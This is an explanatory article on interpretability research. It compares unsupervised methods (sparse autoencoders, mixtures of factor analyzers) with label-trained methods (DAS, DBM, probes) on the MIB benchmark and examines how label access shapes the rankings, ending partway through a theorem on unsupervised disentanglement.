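# Comparing unsupervised and supervised interpretability methods when only one is trained on the labels

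## How the methods work and where labels enter

Interpretability research studies which internal quantities of a trained neural network represent which concepts, and how the network uses them to produce an output. Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity on a large body of text, without a list of concepts to find. Supervised methods also use labelled examples of one particular concept, supplied by a researcher. Papers often rank both kinds of method on one scale, and the supervised methods tend to score higher when the test concerns the concept their labels describe. The conclusions such a ranking can support depend on how each method works and where it uses labels.

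*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tests methods for changing one fact in a language model's internal state without changing a related one. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, can output a city's country or continent when given a few worked examples and the city's name. In the test, a method must alter the model's internal state so that it outputs Asia as Paris's continent but still outputs France as its country. One method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which other researchers had trained on general text. Another is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Chaudhary and Geiger trained on examples of exactly this alteration. DAS did far better. This may be because SAEs divide the model's state into the wrong pieces, or just because it helps to train on the target of the test.

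### Internal vectors, causal variables and swaps

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one internal vector per token at every layer. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for knowledge about cities and other entities in Llama2-7B, where each of these vectors is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers in this field usually call each number a neuron, using the term loosely.

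Single neurons take part in representing several concepts at once, so researchers can't expect to find one neuron for the continent and another for the language. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of interventions on networks, cites work from the 1980s for this observation. Researchers therefore apply a featurizer, a function that rewrites the vector as a new list of numbers, called features, hoping that each feature carries one concept. The simplest useful featurizer is a rotation, which describes the same vector along new axes.

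A causal variable is a quantity in an account that a researcher proposes of how the network does its task. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose in *MIB* that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter printed there. The position is a causal variable. For prompts about cities, the account has one variable for each attribute (continent, country, language) and one for the attribute that the prompt asks about.

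An interchange intervention tests whether some set of features F carries a causal variable X. Run the model on a second input c, such as a sentence about Tokyo, and record the values of F. Then run it on the base input b, a question about Paris, but overwrite F with the recorded values, convert the features back into an ordinary internal vector, and let the run finish. Do the same in the proposed account: work out its answer for b with X set to the value that X has for c. That answer is the counterfactual label. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which network and account agree:

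IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b; F ← F(c)) = H(b; X ← X(c)) ]

Here D is the set of pairs (b, c), N is the network, H is the account, and 1[·] equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

The counterfactual label is easy to produce because it follows from the account and a few known facts, without running the network, but it is only as good as the account. These labels multiply quickly. Chaudhary and Geiger kept 40 cities, which gave them 40 × 40 = 1,600 swaps targeting the country and another 1,600 targeting the continent. This can be counted as a label budget of 40 or of 3,200, and any claim that two methods had equal budgets depends on which count is used.

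Pasting in Tokyo's entire vector is enough to change the continent, so Huang and colleagues also test whether the other attributes stay the same. Their Cause score is the share of swaps after which the targeted attribute takes Tokyo's value, and their Iso score is the share after which the other attributes keep the values they had for Paris. They report the average of the two.

### Fitting features without labels: the SAE

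An SAE is a small network that copies internal vectors by way of a long list of features, few of which may be active at a time. In its standard form, as Chaudhary and Geiger give it, the encoder turns a vector x into features f, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_x) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The W's are matrices and the b's vectors, and training sets them so as to minimise, over a large collection of internal vectors,

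L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate copies. The other term adds up the sizes of all features, so a larger λ forces more of them to zero. A common variant, the top-k SAE, drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest features. Neither loss uses the continent labels.

An SAE never reconstructs the vector perfectly, so replacing the vector with its reconstruction damages the model even before any features are swapped. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by adding the base input's reconstruction error back in after the swap. This avoids the damage, but whatever the SAE failed to capture stays at its base value. If the information about the continent is in the error, no choice of features can change it.

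### Fitting and selecting features with labels: DAS, DBM and probes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS. It looks for a subspace, a set of k directions at right angles to one another, that carries the causal variable. Write U for the matrix whose columns are those directions. Swapping the subspace between the base vector h_b and the other input's vector h_c gives

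h* = h_b + UUᵀ(h_c − h_b)

The part of h* inside the subspace comes from c and everything outside it from b. Training adjusts U by gradient descent, with the network itself frozen, to minimise

L = CE( N(b; h_b → h*), y )

where y is the counterfactual label and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives the labelled output a higher probability. Each training step is thus a rehearsal of the test: the same swap, judged against the same kind of label, on different pairs.

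Desiderata-based masking (DBM), which some papers expand as differential binary masking, leaves the features as they are and learns which of them to swap. It gives each feature a number m and blends the two inputs:

f* = (1 − σ(m/T)) ⊙ f_b + σ(m/T) ⊙ f_c

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. During training the temperature T falls (from 1 towards 0.01 in Mueller and colleagues' runs), so each feature ends up either kept or replaced. The loss is again cross-entropy against the counterfactual label, and Huang and colleagues add a penalty for selecting more features. DBM works on any list of features, including neurons.

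A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from an internal vector h. It is typically a logistic regression, which gives the probability of "Asia" as σ(w·h + w₀), with w and w₀ fitted to labelled examples. The labels describe the input ("this sentence concerns an Asian city"), not what the model should output after a swap. A probe can show that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it. Huang and colleagues included probes in a swapping test by searching for the subspace whose removal left a linear classifier least able to recover the attribute, then swapping that subspace.

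### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's internal vector for a city has two entries, one per neuron, and encodes two attributes. The continent a is +1 for Asia and −1 for Europe. The coastal status b is +1 for a coastal city and −1 for an inland one. The model stores a along the diagonal (1, 1) and b along the other diagonal (1, −1), so the vector is h = (a + b, a − b).

| City | a | b | Internal vector |
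|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | +1 | +1 | (2, 0) |
| Delhi | +1 | −1 | (0, 2) |
| Barcelona | −1 | +1 | (0, −2) |
| Paris | −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) |

Later layers recover the continent from the sign of h₁ + h₂ and whether the city is coastal from the sign of h₁ − h₂. The task is to change Paris's continent to Tokyo's while keeping Paris inland. The correct result is (0, 2), Delhi's vector.

A mask over neurons cannot change Paris's continent to Tokyo's while leaving the coast answer unchanged. Swapping the first neuron, or both, turns Paris into Tokyo, which changes the coast answer too. Swapping the second neuron, or neither, changes nothing. The partial masks that DBM uses during training only move the vector along the line between (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Over all sixteen ordered pairs of cities, with equal numbers of continent and coast questions, the best mask scores 75%, which is no better than swapping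 nothing. Swapping nothing gets every coast answer right, and gets the continent answer right whenever the two cities share a continent. Swapping a single neuron scores 50%, if a sum of exactly zero counts as a miss.

*DAS* with k = 1 learns one direction, at an angle θ to the first neuron's axis. Swapping Tokyo into Paris along this direction gives (2 cos 2θ, 2 sin 2θ), which has the right continent for every θ between −22.5° and 67.5°, including 0°, the first neuron itself. The coast label for the same pair ("still inland") narrows the range to between 22.5° and 67.5°. Over all the pairs, the loss is lowest at 45°, the diagonal. There UUᵀ(h_c − h_b) equals (2, 2), so Paris moves to (0, 2), as required. Every other swap also works, so IIA is 100%.

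A probe trained on all four cities also finds the diagonal. If it is trained only on Tokyo and Paris, it uses the first neuron instead, which separates those two cities perfectly and encodes both attributes.

An SAE may or may not find it. Suppose the SAE learned four features that point along the diagonals, one each for Asia, Europe, coastal and inland. Paris activates "Europe" and "inland" at √2 each. A mask that swaps the Asia and Europe features turns "Europe" off and "Asia" on, which gives (0, 2). The SAE with DBM then scores 100%, the same as DAS. If the SAE instead learned one feature for each kind of city (coastal Asian, inland Asian, coastal European and inland European), the features point along the neurons' own axes, so no selection among them can do better than the neurons did.

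Both versions copy all four vectors perfectly, so the penalty on active features decides between them. With decoder directions of length 1, the penalty for each city is 2√2, or about 2.83, in the diagonal version and 2 in the other. On this data, the version that fails the test therefore has the lower loss. Text that mentions only one attribute at a time has the opposite effect. A vector that carries the continent alone is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and its penalty is about 1.41 in the diagonal version and still 2 in the other. If such single-attribute vectors make up more than about 59% of the training set, the diagonal version has the lower average loss. The features an SAE learns here depend on which attributes the text mentions together, not on whether later layers use the continent.

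Geiger and colleagues made the case for rotations with a similar network, which rotates its two inputs by 20° before computing their logical "and". Copying the first neuron's value from the input (true, true) into a run on (false, true) leaves the output false, but the output would become true if that neuron represented the first input. Once the rotation is undone, every such swap gives the expected output. They then trained a network to decide whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. On that network, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the assignment to neurons closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73, all on training data.

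### Where information about the target gets in

A method's label access is which labels it uses and when it uses them. Before any method runs, someone has to *name the variable*, which means deciding that continents, for example, matter, writing prompts about them and working out the labels. In a test on known variables, every method depends on this step because it produces the test set.

Labels can then help to *fit the features*. DAS and probes use them here. An SAE does not, and neurons need no fitting.

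Labels can help to *select features*. An SAE has thousands of features, and the ones for "continent" have to be picked out. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on attribute labels and kept the features whose weights exceeded a threshold. Their results table lists the SAE's supervision as "None", which is accurate for fitting the SAE but not for selecting its features. Chaudhary and Geiger, and later Mueller and colleagues, used DBM with counterfactual labels. The "unsupervised" method therefore used labels in all three papers, though not the same labels.

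Finally, labels can *tune settings*, such as the layer, the token position, the number of directions k, the size of a penalty, or the strength of the push when steering a model's output. Huang and colleagues tried every layer and reported each method's highest score on the test split. This gives every method the same advantage, but it favors those whose scores vary most from layer to layer. A setting tuned in one method may also be fitted in another. Ordinary DAS takes k as given, while Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), uses the labels to learn the size of the subspace during training. The labels can also come from an earlier study. For their test on cities, Mueller and colleagues set k to an eighth of the vector's length based on Huang and colleagues' experiments.

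| Method | Fitting features | Selecting features | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with DBM | nothing to fit | counterfactual labels | layer, position |
| SAE with DBM (Chaudhary and Geiger; Mueller and colleagues) | general text, no labels | counterfactual labels | layer, position |
| SAE with classifier (Huang and colleagues) | text naming the training entities, no labels | attribute labels | layer, threshold |
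| Probe subspace (Huang and colleagues) | attribute labels | not needed | layer, k |
| DAS | counterfactual labels | not needed | layer, position, k |

A count of labels leaves out another resource, unlabelled text from the task itself. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs without labels on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, so every sentence used to train an SAE for cities named a city from the training split. Chaudhary and Geiger tested SAEs that had already been trained on general text. Training on task-specific text may well help, but the worked example shows that text in which two attributes always appear together can push an SAE towards features that merge them.

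### What a score can be an answer to

*Which method gives the best result for a known variable?* Someone who has labels for the continent and wants to change it should use the method that scores highest. DAS can be included even though it trained on the labels, because the labels were available. The comparison is fair as long as every method could use the same budget in the way that suits it best.

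To test whether SAE features, neurons or some other units divide the internal vector more usefully, a comparison should hold selection and tuning fixed and change only the featurizer. For example, DBM can be run with the same labels on neurons and then on SAE features. DAS does not belong in that ranking because its features are trained on the labels. It can serve as a ceiling, and Chaudhary and Geiger use it this way, calling it a "skyline". Its high score shows that separate directions for country and continent exist in GPT-2 small, and an SAE whose features spanned those directions could match it.

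This kind of ceiling should be interpreted with some care. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random, untrained weights, which solve the matching task only at chance. DAS did not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough random network contains directions that happen to work. They take the small-network result as a check that DAS does not create behaviour that the network lacks. The large-network result matters more for anyone who runs DAS on long internal vectors with few examples, where a real ceiling can be distinguished from a lucky search only by measuring accuracy on fresh inputs.

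A perfect score also doesn't show that the model represents the variable as a single unit. In BERT, an older language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation then split that subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Training on the entailment label had only located the subspace where the model stored both words.

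DAS can't find a variable without labels for it, whereas an SAE learns its features before anyone proposes a variable such as continent. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues that the bad results for SAEs come from tasks in which the concept is an input, such as detecting or steering towards a given topic, and the good ones from tasks in which concepts are the output. IIA is of little use for measuring discovery, because it can't be computed until someone has proposed X. SAE features come without descriptions, and Peng and colleagues treat describing them as a separate task. The usual method is to show a language model texts on which a feature is high and texts on which it is low, and ask what the high ones share. A test of discovery therefore scores the SAE and the describer together, and a failure can come from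 either.

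## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because researchers tended to test each new method in their own way, which made it hard to tell whether the new methods were any better. One of its two tracks concerns circuits, the parts of a network that a task depends on. The other, the causal variable track, includes both DAS and SAEs and tests how well methods find the features of an internal vector that carry an already proposed variable. In this track, DAS has the highest average score for all but one combination of model and variable, and SAE features score below plain neurons in every combination where both were tested.

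Comparing SAE features with neurons gives much better evidence about SAEs than DAS's lead does, although the differences are smaller and the comparison still isn't perfectly matched.

### Tasks and counterfactual pairs

The causal variable track covers five tasks and four language models. One task consists of RAVEL's questions about cities. Two are multiple-choice tasks: MCQA, where the prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the easier part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The other two are two-digit addition and indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

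| Task | Causal variables | Models | Training / validation / public test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | continent, country, language | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 100,000 / 16,000 / 1,000 |
| MCQA | position of the right answer, answer letter | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 110 / 50 / 50 |
| ARC (Easy) | position of the right answer, answer letter | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 2,251 / 570 / 1,188 |
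| Addition | whether to carry a one | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 34,400 / 4,920 / 1,000 |
| IOI | position and name of the subject | GPT-2 small | 10,000 / 10,000 / 1,000 |

MIB fixes the counterfactual inputs in advance, so all methods work with the same swaps. Mueller and colleagues exclude any example where the model gets the base input or one of its counterfactuals wrong. MIB also has a private test set, which researchers can use only by uploading their features to a public leaderboard. The splits separate training questions from test questions, but the variables are the same in every split, so DAS always has labels for the variable it is tested on.

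The choice of counterfactual inputs determines which variables a test can distinguish. One MCQA question states that salmon meat is pink and offers A gray, B black, C white and D pink. In one of its counterfactuals, pink is third and the letters are E, Z, F and L, so the right answer is F. If a method swaps in the counterfactual's position for the right answer, the model should give C, the letter of the third option in the original question. If the method swaps in the answer letter instead, the model should give F. A counterfactual that moved pink to third place but kept the letters A to D would give C in both cases, so it couldn't separate the two variables.

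MIB averages scores over pairs that change the position, pairs that change the letters and pairs that change both. When the target is the position, swapping nothing gives the right output on the pairs that change only the letters, so a method that does nothing scores about 33 on average. On RAVEL it would score about 50, because half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets and half ask about another one, which should stay the same. The scores reported below of 51 for position and 64 for continent are therefore only about 18 and 14 points above these baselines.

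Addition shows how badly chosen pairs can make even a method with plenty of labels give misleading results. The proposed account is the procedure taught in school: add the units, carry a one if needed, then add the tens. Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. Only the first sum needs a carry, so swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random ones like this. The other half change the carry and little else, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Swapping the carry in that pair should change 92 to 82, but so would swapping the tens digit of the finished answer. On these pairs, Mueller and colleagues at first seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1. The same approach failed completely on random pairs, and they concluded that the features probably held the tens digit.

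Mueller and colleagues ran IOI only on GPT-2 small, searched only four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that earlier research had identified, and measured squared error instead of IIA. The IOI results include no SAE, so they can't be used to compare SAEs with neurons.

### Which methods used labels, and for what

The simplest baseline swaps the full vector and needs labels only to choose a layer and a token. Three other methods start from neurons, the features of publicly released SAEs, or principal components, none of which were fitted with labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes vectors along new axes, ordered by how much the data vary along each. All three methods then use DBM to select features with the same counterfactual labels that DAS uses to fit its directions.

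Mueller and colleagues gave the trained methods the same pairs and the same learning rate on each task except IOI. At every layer, they tried a few token positions and kept the best one. They reported both the average over layers and the result for the best layer. They say they didn't search exhaustively for good settings for any of the methods.

DAS uses the labels to fit far more numbers than DBM does. Internal vectors in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 entries, so DBM learns 2,304 numbers for a mask over neurons. For the position of the right answer, DAS learns 16 directions of 2,304 entries each, or 36,864 numbers. For the continent, it learns 288 directions, or more than 660,000 numbers. The researchers also set the number of directions separately for each variable. For the answer letter, they allowed half as many directions as the vector has entries, reasoning that tokens occupy a larger space.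 This is sensible, but it is another way that DAS uses knowledge of the variable that the SAE does not have.

### The two parts of the gap

Averaged over layers, the scores for the continent in Gemma-2 are 75 for DAS, 66 for DBM on neurons and 64 for DBM on SAE features. Of the 11 points between DAS and SAE features, 9 separate DAS from neurons and only 2 separate neurons from SAE features.

The 9-point difference reflects both DAS's ability to use directions that don't line up with single neurons and its fitting of those directions to the labels. The 2-point difference is the fairer measure of SAE features as units, because DBM selected both the features and the neurons using the same pairs and the same loss.

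Splitting the gap the same way for the position of the right answer in MCQA gives quite a different result. In Gemma-2, DAS scores 77, neurons 63 and SAE features 51. The total gap is 26 points, with 14 between DAS and neurons and 12 between neurons and SAE features. The labels used by DAS can't explain the SAE's 12-point deficit relative to neurons.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons with DBM | SAE with DBM | DAS minus neurons | Neurons minus SAE |
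|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 64 | 9 | 2 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 | 53 | 49 | 4 | 4 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 62 | 54 | 53 | 8 | 1 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 68 | 64 | 7 | 4 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 | 53 | 50 | 5 | 3 |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 | 58 | 55 | 5 | 3 |
| Position (MCQA), Gemma-2 | 77 | 63 | 51 | 14 | 12 |
| Position (MCQA), Llama-3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 11 | 8 |
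| Position (ARC), Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 54 | 13 | 9 |
| Position (ARC), Llama-3.1 | 74 | 69 | 55 | 5 | 14 |

On RAVEL, the difference between neurons and SAE features averages about 3 points. For position, it averages about 11 points, the same as the difference between DAS and neurons.

The RAVEL differences are too small to draw strong conclusions from any one of them. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a single score near 65 is about 1.5 points, and the table gives no margins of error. The order for the continent in Gemma-2 also reverses at the best layer, where the SAE scores 72 and neurons score 71. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for each layer alongside those of its own method. Neurons' 2-point average lead comes largely from the first four layers, where they are ahead of SAE features by about 9 points. A researcher who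 wanted to change a city's continent wouldn't choose one of those layers. Over the other 22 layers, neurons lead by about 1 point on average, and the SAE is ahead in six of them.

The deficit for position is harder to dismiss. MCQA has only 50 test questions, so the 12-point gap there might be partly luck, but ARC has 1,188 and its gaps are 9 and 14 points. The deficit also appears in the best-layer scores for MCQA on Gemma-2, where neurons reach 84 and the SAE reaches 65.

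Before MIB, Chaudhary and Geiger compared SAEs with neurons on GPT-2 small, and the four SAEs they tested struggled to match the neurons. MIB repeated this design with larger models, newer SAEs and several more variables. The earlier result still holds, though the newer SAEs come close to the neurons on RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues note that their result also agrees with AxBench, a benchmark for steering.

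### What still differs between neurons and SAE features

Equal supervision doesn't make the comparison perfectly even, partly because the dictionaries differ in size. A mask over an SAE has many times more entries than a mask over neurons, and it has to learn them from the same examples. Still, a shortage of data doesn't seem to be the main problem. In MCQA, Mueller and colleagues trained on about 300 pairs for eight passes in batches of 64, which gives only about 40 updates. On ARC they had about 9,000 pairs and made several hundred updates, so with more data the SAE should have come much closer to the neurons. The gap between them was smaller on ARC than in MCQA for Gemma-2 (9 points instead of 12), but larger for Llama-3.1 (14 instead of 8). Dictionary size may still matter in other ways. For instance, a learning rate that suits a few thousand neurons might suit a large dictionary badly,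 and nobody tuned it for either.

Mueller and colleagues suspected that PCA did badly on MCQA because about 100 examples were too few to compute good components. Their ARC results support this. For position in Gemma-2, DBM on principal components scores 52 on MCQA and 64 on ARC, while DBM on neurons scores 63 on both.

The reconstruction error is a more promising explanation. Because MIB keeps the base input's error in place, a mask that selects every SAE feature still doesn't swap the whole vector:

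h* = x̂_c + (h_b − x̂_b)

Here x̂_b and x̂_c are the SAE's reconstructions of the two vectors, and the term in brackets is the reconstruction error on the base input. A mask that selects every neuron instead gives exactly h_c. DBM on neurons can therefore always swap the full vector, which DBM on SAE features cannot do.

This restriction might be lowering the SAE's position scores considerably. At the best layer for Gemma-2 on MCQA, swapping the full vector, with no featurizer or mask, scores 77, while the best SAE result is 65. The SAE also scores below the full vector in the other three tests of position: 65 against 68 for Llama-3.1 on MCQA, 70 against 74 for Gemma-2 on ARC, and 67 against 72 for Llama-3.1 on ARC. On RAVEL's continents, the SAE does much better than the full vector, at 72 against 62 in both models. Plausibly, the SAEs reconstruct facts about a city reasonably well but lose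 some of the information about an answer's position in a list. Alternatively, the features may contain that information, but DBM failed to select them. Swapping all SAE features at once would help to distinguish these explanations. If that also scored well below the full vector, the reconstruction error would be the cause.

SAEs also differ from neurons in that they need text to train on. MIB uses Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs trained on general text. Lists of lettered options are presumably rare in such text, and SAE training does little to encourage features for rare patterns. MIB's results therefore apply to these particular SAEs and don't rule out that an SAE trained on multiple-choice questions would represent the position well.

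### The skyline in the top row

DAS won, which Mueller and colleagues call "not surprising" because no other method learned its features with supervision from the causal account. They write that DAS serves as a "skyline" for judging unsupervised featurizers. In their abstract, they also call DAS supervised and compare SAE features with neurons.

The results table shows much less of this. DAS is in the top row, formatted like the others, and the caption describes all rows as baseline results. Nothing marks DAS as a ceiling, and no column shows which labels each method used. A plus sign in the PCA and SAE rows shows that they build on DBM, but the row labelled just "DBM" is the one for neurons, so a newcomer would struggle to identify the two rows that make the most useful comparison. A reader who looks only at the table will most likely conclude that DAS is the best interpretability method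 and SAEs are among the worst.

DAS outperforms DBM on neurons, which shows that some directions are better units of analysis than neurons and that DAS can use labels to find them. Mueller and colleagues also conclude that directions which don't line up with neurons are generally better units, which goes a little too far. Principal components don't line up with neurons either, and DBM does no better on them than on neurons in most of the tests. The DAS result therefore gives little reason to expect that an arbitrary set of rotated directions would be an improvement.

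A ceiling is useful when every method does badly. For the carry in Gemma-2, neurons score 33 and SAE features 32, both at chance. DAS scores only 31, even though its directions are fitted to the labels. Without that result, one might blame the featurizers for the low scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable or may store it in a way that no set of linear directions can capture. In either case, the carry can't be used to rank the other methods on Gemma-2.

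DAS evidently didn't need a large number of labels to win on MCQA. With 110 training questions, it averaged 77 for position in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. It did about equally well on ARC, at 76 and 74, with twenty times as many questions. The MCQA test questions were new, so DAS hadn't simply memorised the answers, although all MCQA questions ask about the colour of an object and follow the same format. MIB doesn't vary the number of labels, so it is unknown how few would have been too few.

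### Supervised methods that beat the skyline

Later entries treated DAS as a rival to beat. The BlackboxNLP workshop, an annual meeting on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe. One team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. Both add non-linear steps to the featurizer during training, so that it can combine parts of the vector in more complicated ways than a rotation can. The more elaborate version computes

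u = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d u)

where W_u and W_d are learned matrices, GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler version, which the organisers call orthogonal, applies only the tanh.

Both versions clearly beat DAS on RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the only model for which the team submitted RAVEL results. The orthogonal version averages 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, where DAS averages 75, 58 and 63. The gains on MCQA are smaller. For position in Llama-3.1, the more elaborate version scores 81 and DAS 77. There is no gain on the carry, where the orthogonal version scores 53 and DAS 54.

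Arad and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these results. They cite recent work finding that non-linear featurizers are expressive enough to locate potentially any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. A sufficiently flexible featurizer could compute the counterfactual answer itself and output whichever vector makes the network produce it. The swap would then succeed even though the variable was in the featurizer, not the network. They say further controls are needed to rule this out. The failure on the carry is mildly reassuring, since a featurizer that could produce any variable this way should have succeeded there too, but it concerns only the simpler of the two entries.

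However, Arad and colleagues also say that the elaborate version applies its extra layers only during training. If only an ordinary set of directions remains at test time, the featurizer is much less able to compute answers itself. The result would then mean that DAS had missed better directions. So either the new scores are inflated, or DAS was never a true ceiling for directions in these models. The organisers call DAS the best-performing baseline, a rather different role from the one Mueller and colleagues gave it.

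These entries also help show why the total gap between supervised methods and SAEs is a poor measure of SAEs. For the continent in Llama-3.1, the gap between the best supervised method and the SAE was 11 points when MIB appeared, and is 20 with the orthogonal version. The SAE and its 4-point distance from the neurons did not change.

### A mixture fitted on the benchmark's own inputs

The best result for a featurizer trained without labels comes from Shafran and colleagues. They argue that single directions are the wrong unit for many concepts, and that a model's internal vectors fall into regions, each with its own few directions of variation. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), is an older statistical technique that describes each vector x in region k as

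x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its main directions of variation, z holds the position along those directions, and ε is noise. Training chooses the regions and directions that make the observed vectors most probable. It uses no labels. To test MFA on MIB, they let DBM choose which parts to swap, as Mueller and colleagues had done for SAEs. The table gives scores at the best layer, so they aren't comparable with the layer averages above.

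| Variable and model | PCA with DBM | SAE with DBM | MFA with DBM | Neurons with DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Position (MCQA), Gemma-2 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
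| Language, Llama-3.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Position (MCQA), Llama-3.1 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAE in all eight rows and beats neurons in five. It also beats DAS on the continent variable in both models, without using labels to fit its features. This would be impressive for an unsupervised featurizer, and it suggests that the ceiling may be reachable for at least some variables.

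However, MFA's margin over DAS is very thin. Shafran and colleagues took the other methods' scores from MIB, but some of their figures are lower than those in MIB's table, which lists DAS at 85 for the continent in Gemma-2 and 83 in Llama-3.1. Against those figures, MFA is ahead by about a point or less in Gemma-2 and slightly behind in Llama-3.1. MFA's scores are also the best of several combinations of settings on the validation split, and choosing the best result on the same data used for scoring tends to raise the score a little. It is safer to say that MFA matches DAS on the continent.

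A larger problem with the comparison to SAEs is that the two methods had the same access to labels but were trained on different unlabelled text. Shafran and colleagues fitted MFA on internal vectors from MIB's own training split. For RAVEL, they combined the training data for continent, country and language and fitted a separate mixture at each layer, with 400 passes over the data. They used none of the labels, but every vector came from the kind of prompt that appears in the test. The SAEs were the public ones from MIB, which had not been fitted on that split.

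This text may matter a great deal for MFA in particular. Shafran and colleagues point out that a mixture covers only the regions that occur in its training data and may fit badly elsewhere. A mixture with 25 or 50 regions, fitted only on prompts about cities, can use all of them to capture differences between those prompts. That is enough for several regions per continent but too few for one per country, which might be one reason MFA does so much better on continents. When the researchers restricted DBM to swapping only the centres of the regions in Gemma-2, the scores on RAVEL hardly changed, but the score for position in MCQA fell from 80 to 39.

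In another of their checks, a single factor analyzer, which treats all vectors as one region, matched the full mixture on RAVEL. The division into regions therefore looks less important there, since a small number of directions fitted to prompts about cities was sufficient. On MCQA, the single analyzer reached only about 35 in either model, so the regions clearly help with position.

Task text alone can't explain MFA's lead over the SAEs. Mueller and colleagues also computed their principal components from the task data, and PCA still did no better than the SAEs on most of RAVEL. But PCA and MFA differ in several other ways, including the noise term, the number of features and the form of DBM. For MFA, Shafran and colleagues used a variant of DBM that first assigns each vector to its most likely region. The results don't show how much of MFA's lead comes from the model of regions, the text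 or the DBM variant.

DBM used counterfactual labels to select features for both MFA and neurons, and neither method used labels to fit features. Shafran and colleagues add to the confusion by counting DBM on neurons as a strong supervised baseline and MFA as an unsupervised method, which makes MFA's five wins over neurons look like wins over a method with more labels. If anything, MFA had the advantage, since it could learn from the training prompts before selection began.

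Two experiments would show how much the task text contributes: training an SAE on the same vectors from MIB's training split, and running MIB's tests on a mixture trained on general text. Shafran and colleagues have already trained twelve such mixtures, on 100 million internal vectors each, but they used them for other experiments and fitted new ones for MIB.

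## Tests in which the right features are known

Nobody knows the right features of Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1, so MIB's scores rank methods without measuring how much each one missed. DAS serves as a ceiling in MIB, but later entries beat it. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial data from features they chose, or by taking a task they already know how a real model solves and working out a reference set of features for it. An SAE may still fall short on such tests for reasons unrelated to its quality, and a theorem from research on images explains the most basic reason.

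### What unlabelled data can't decide

In the late 2010s, several groups trained networks on unlabelled images, hoping the networks would learn separate factors for, say, an object's size and brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the images alone can't determine such factors.

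Suppose that the images depend on d ≥ 2 independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with a density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j, so every entry of f(z) depends on every original factor.

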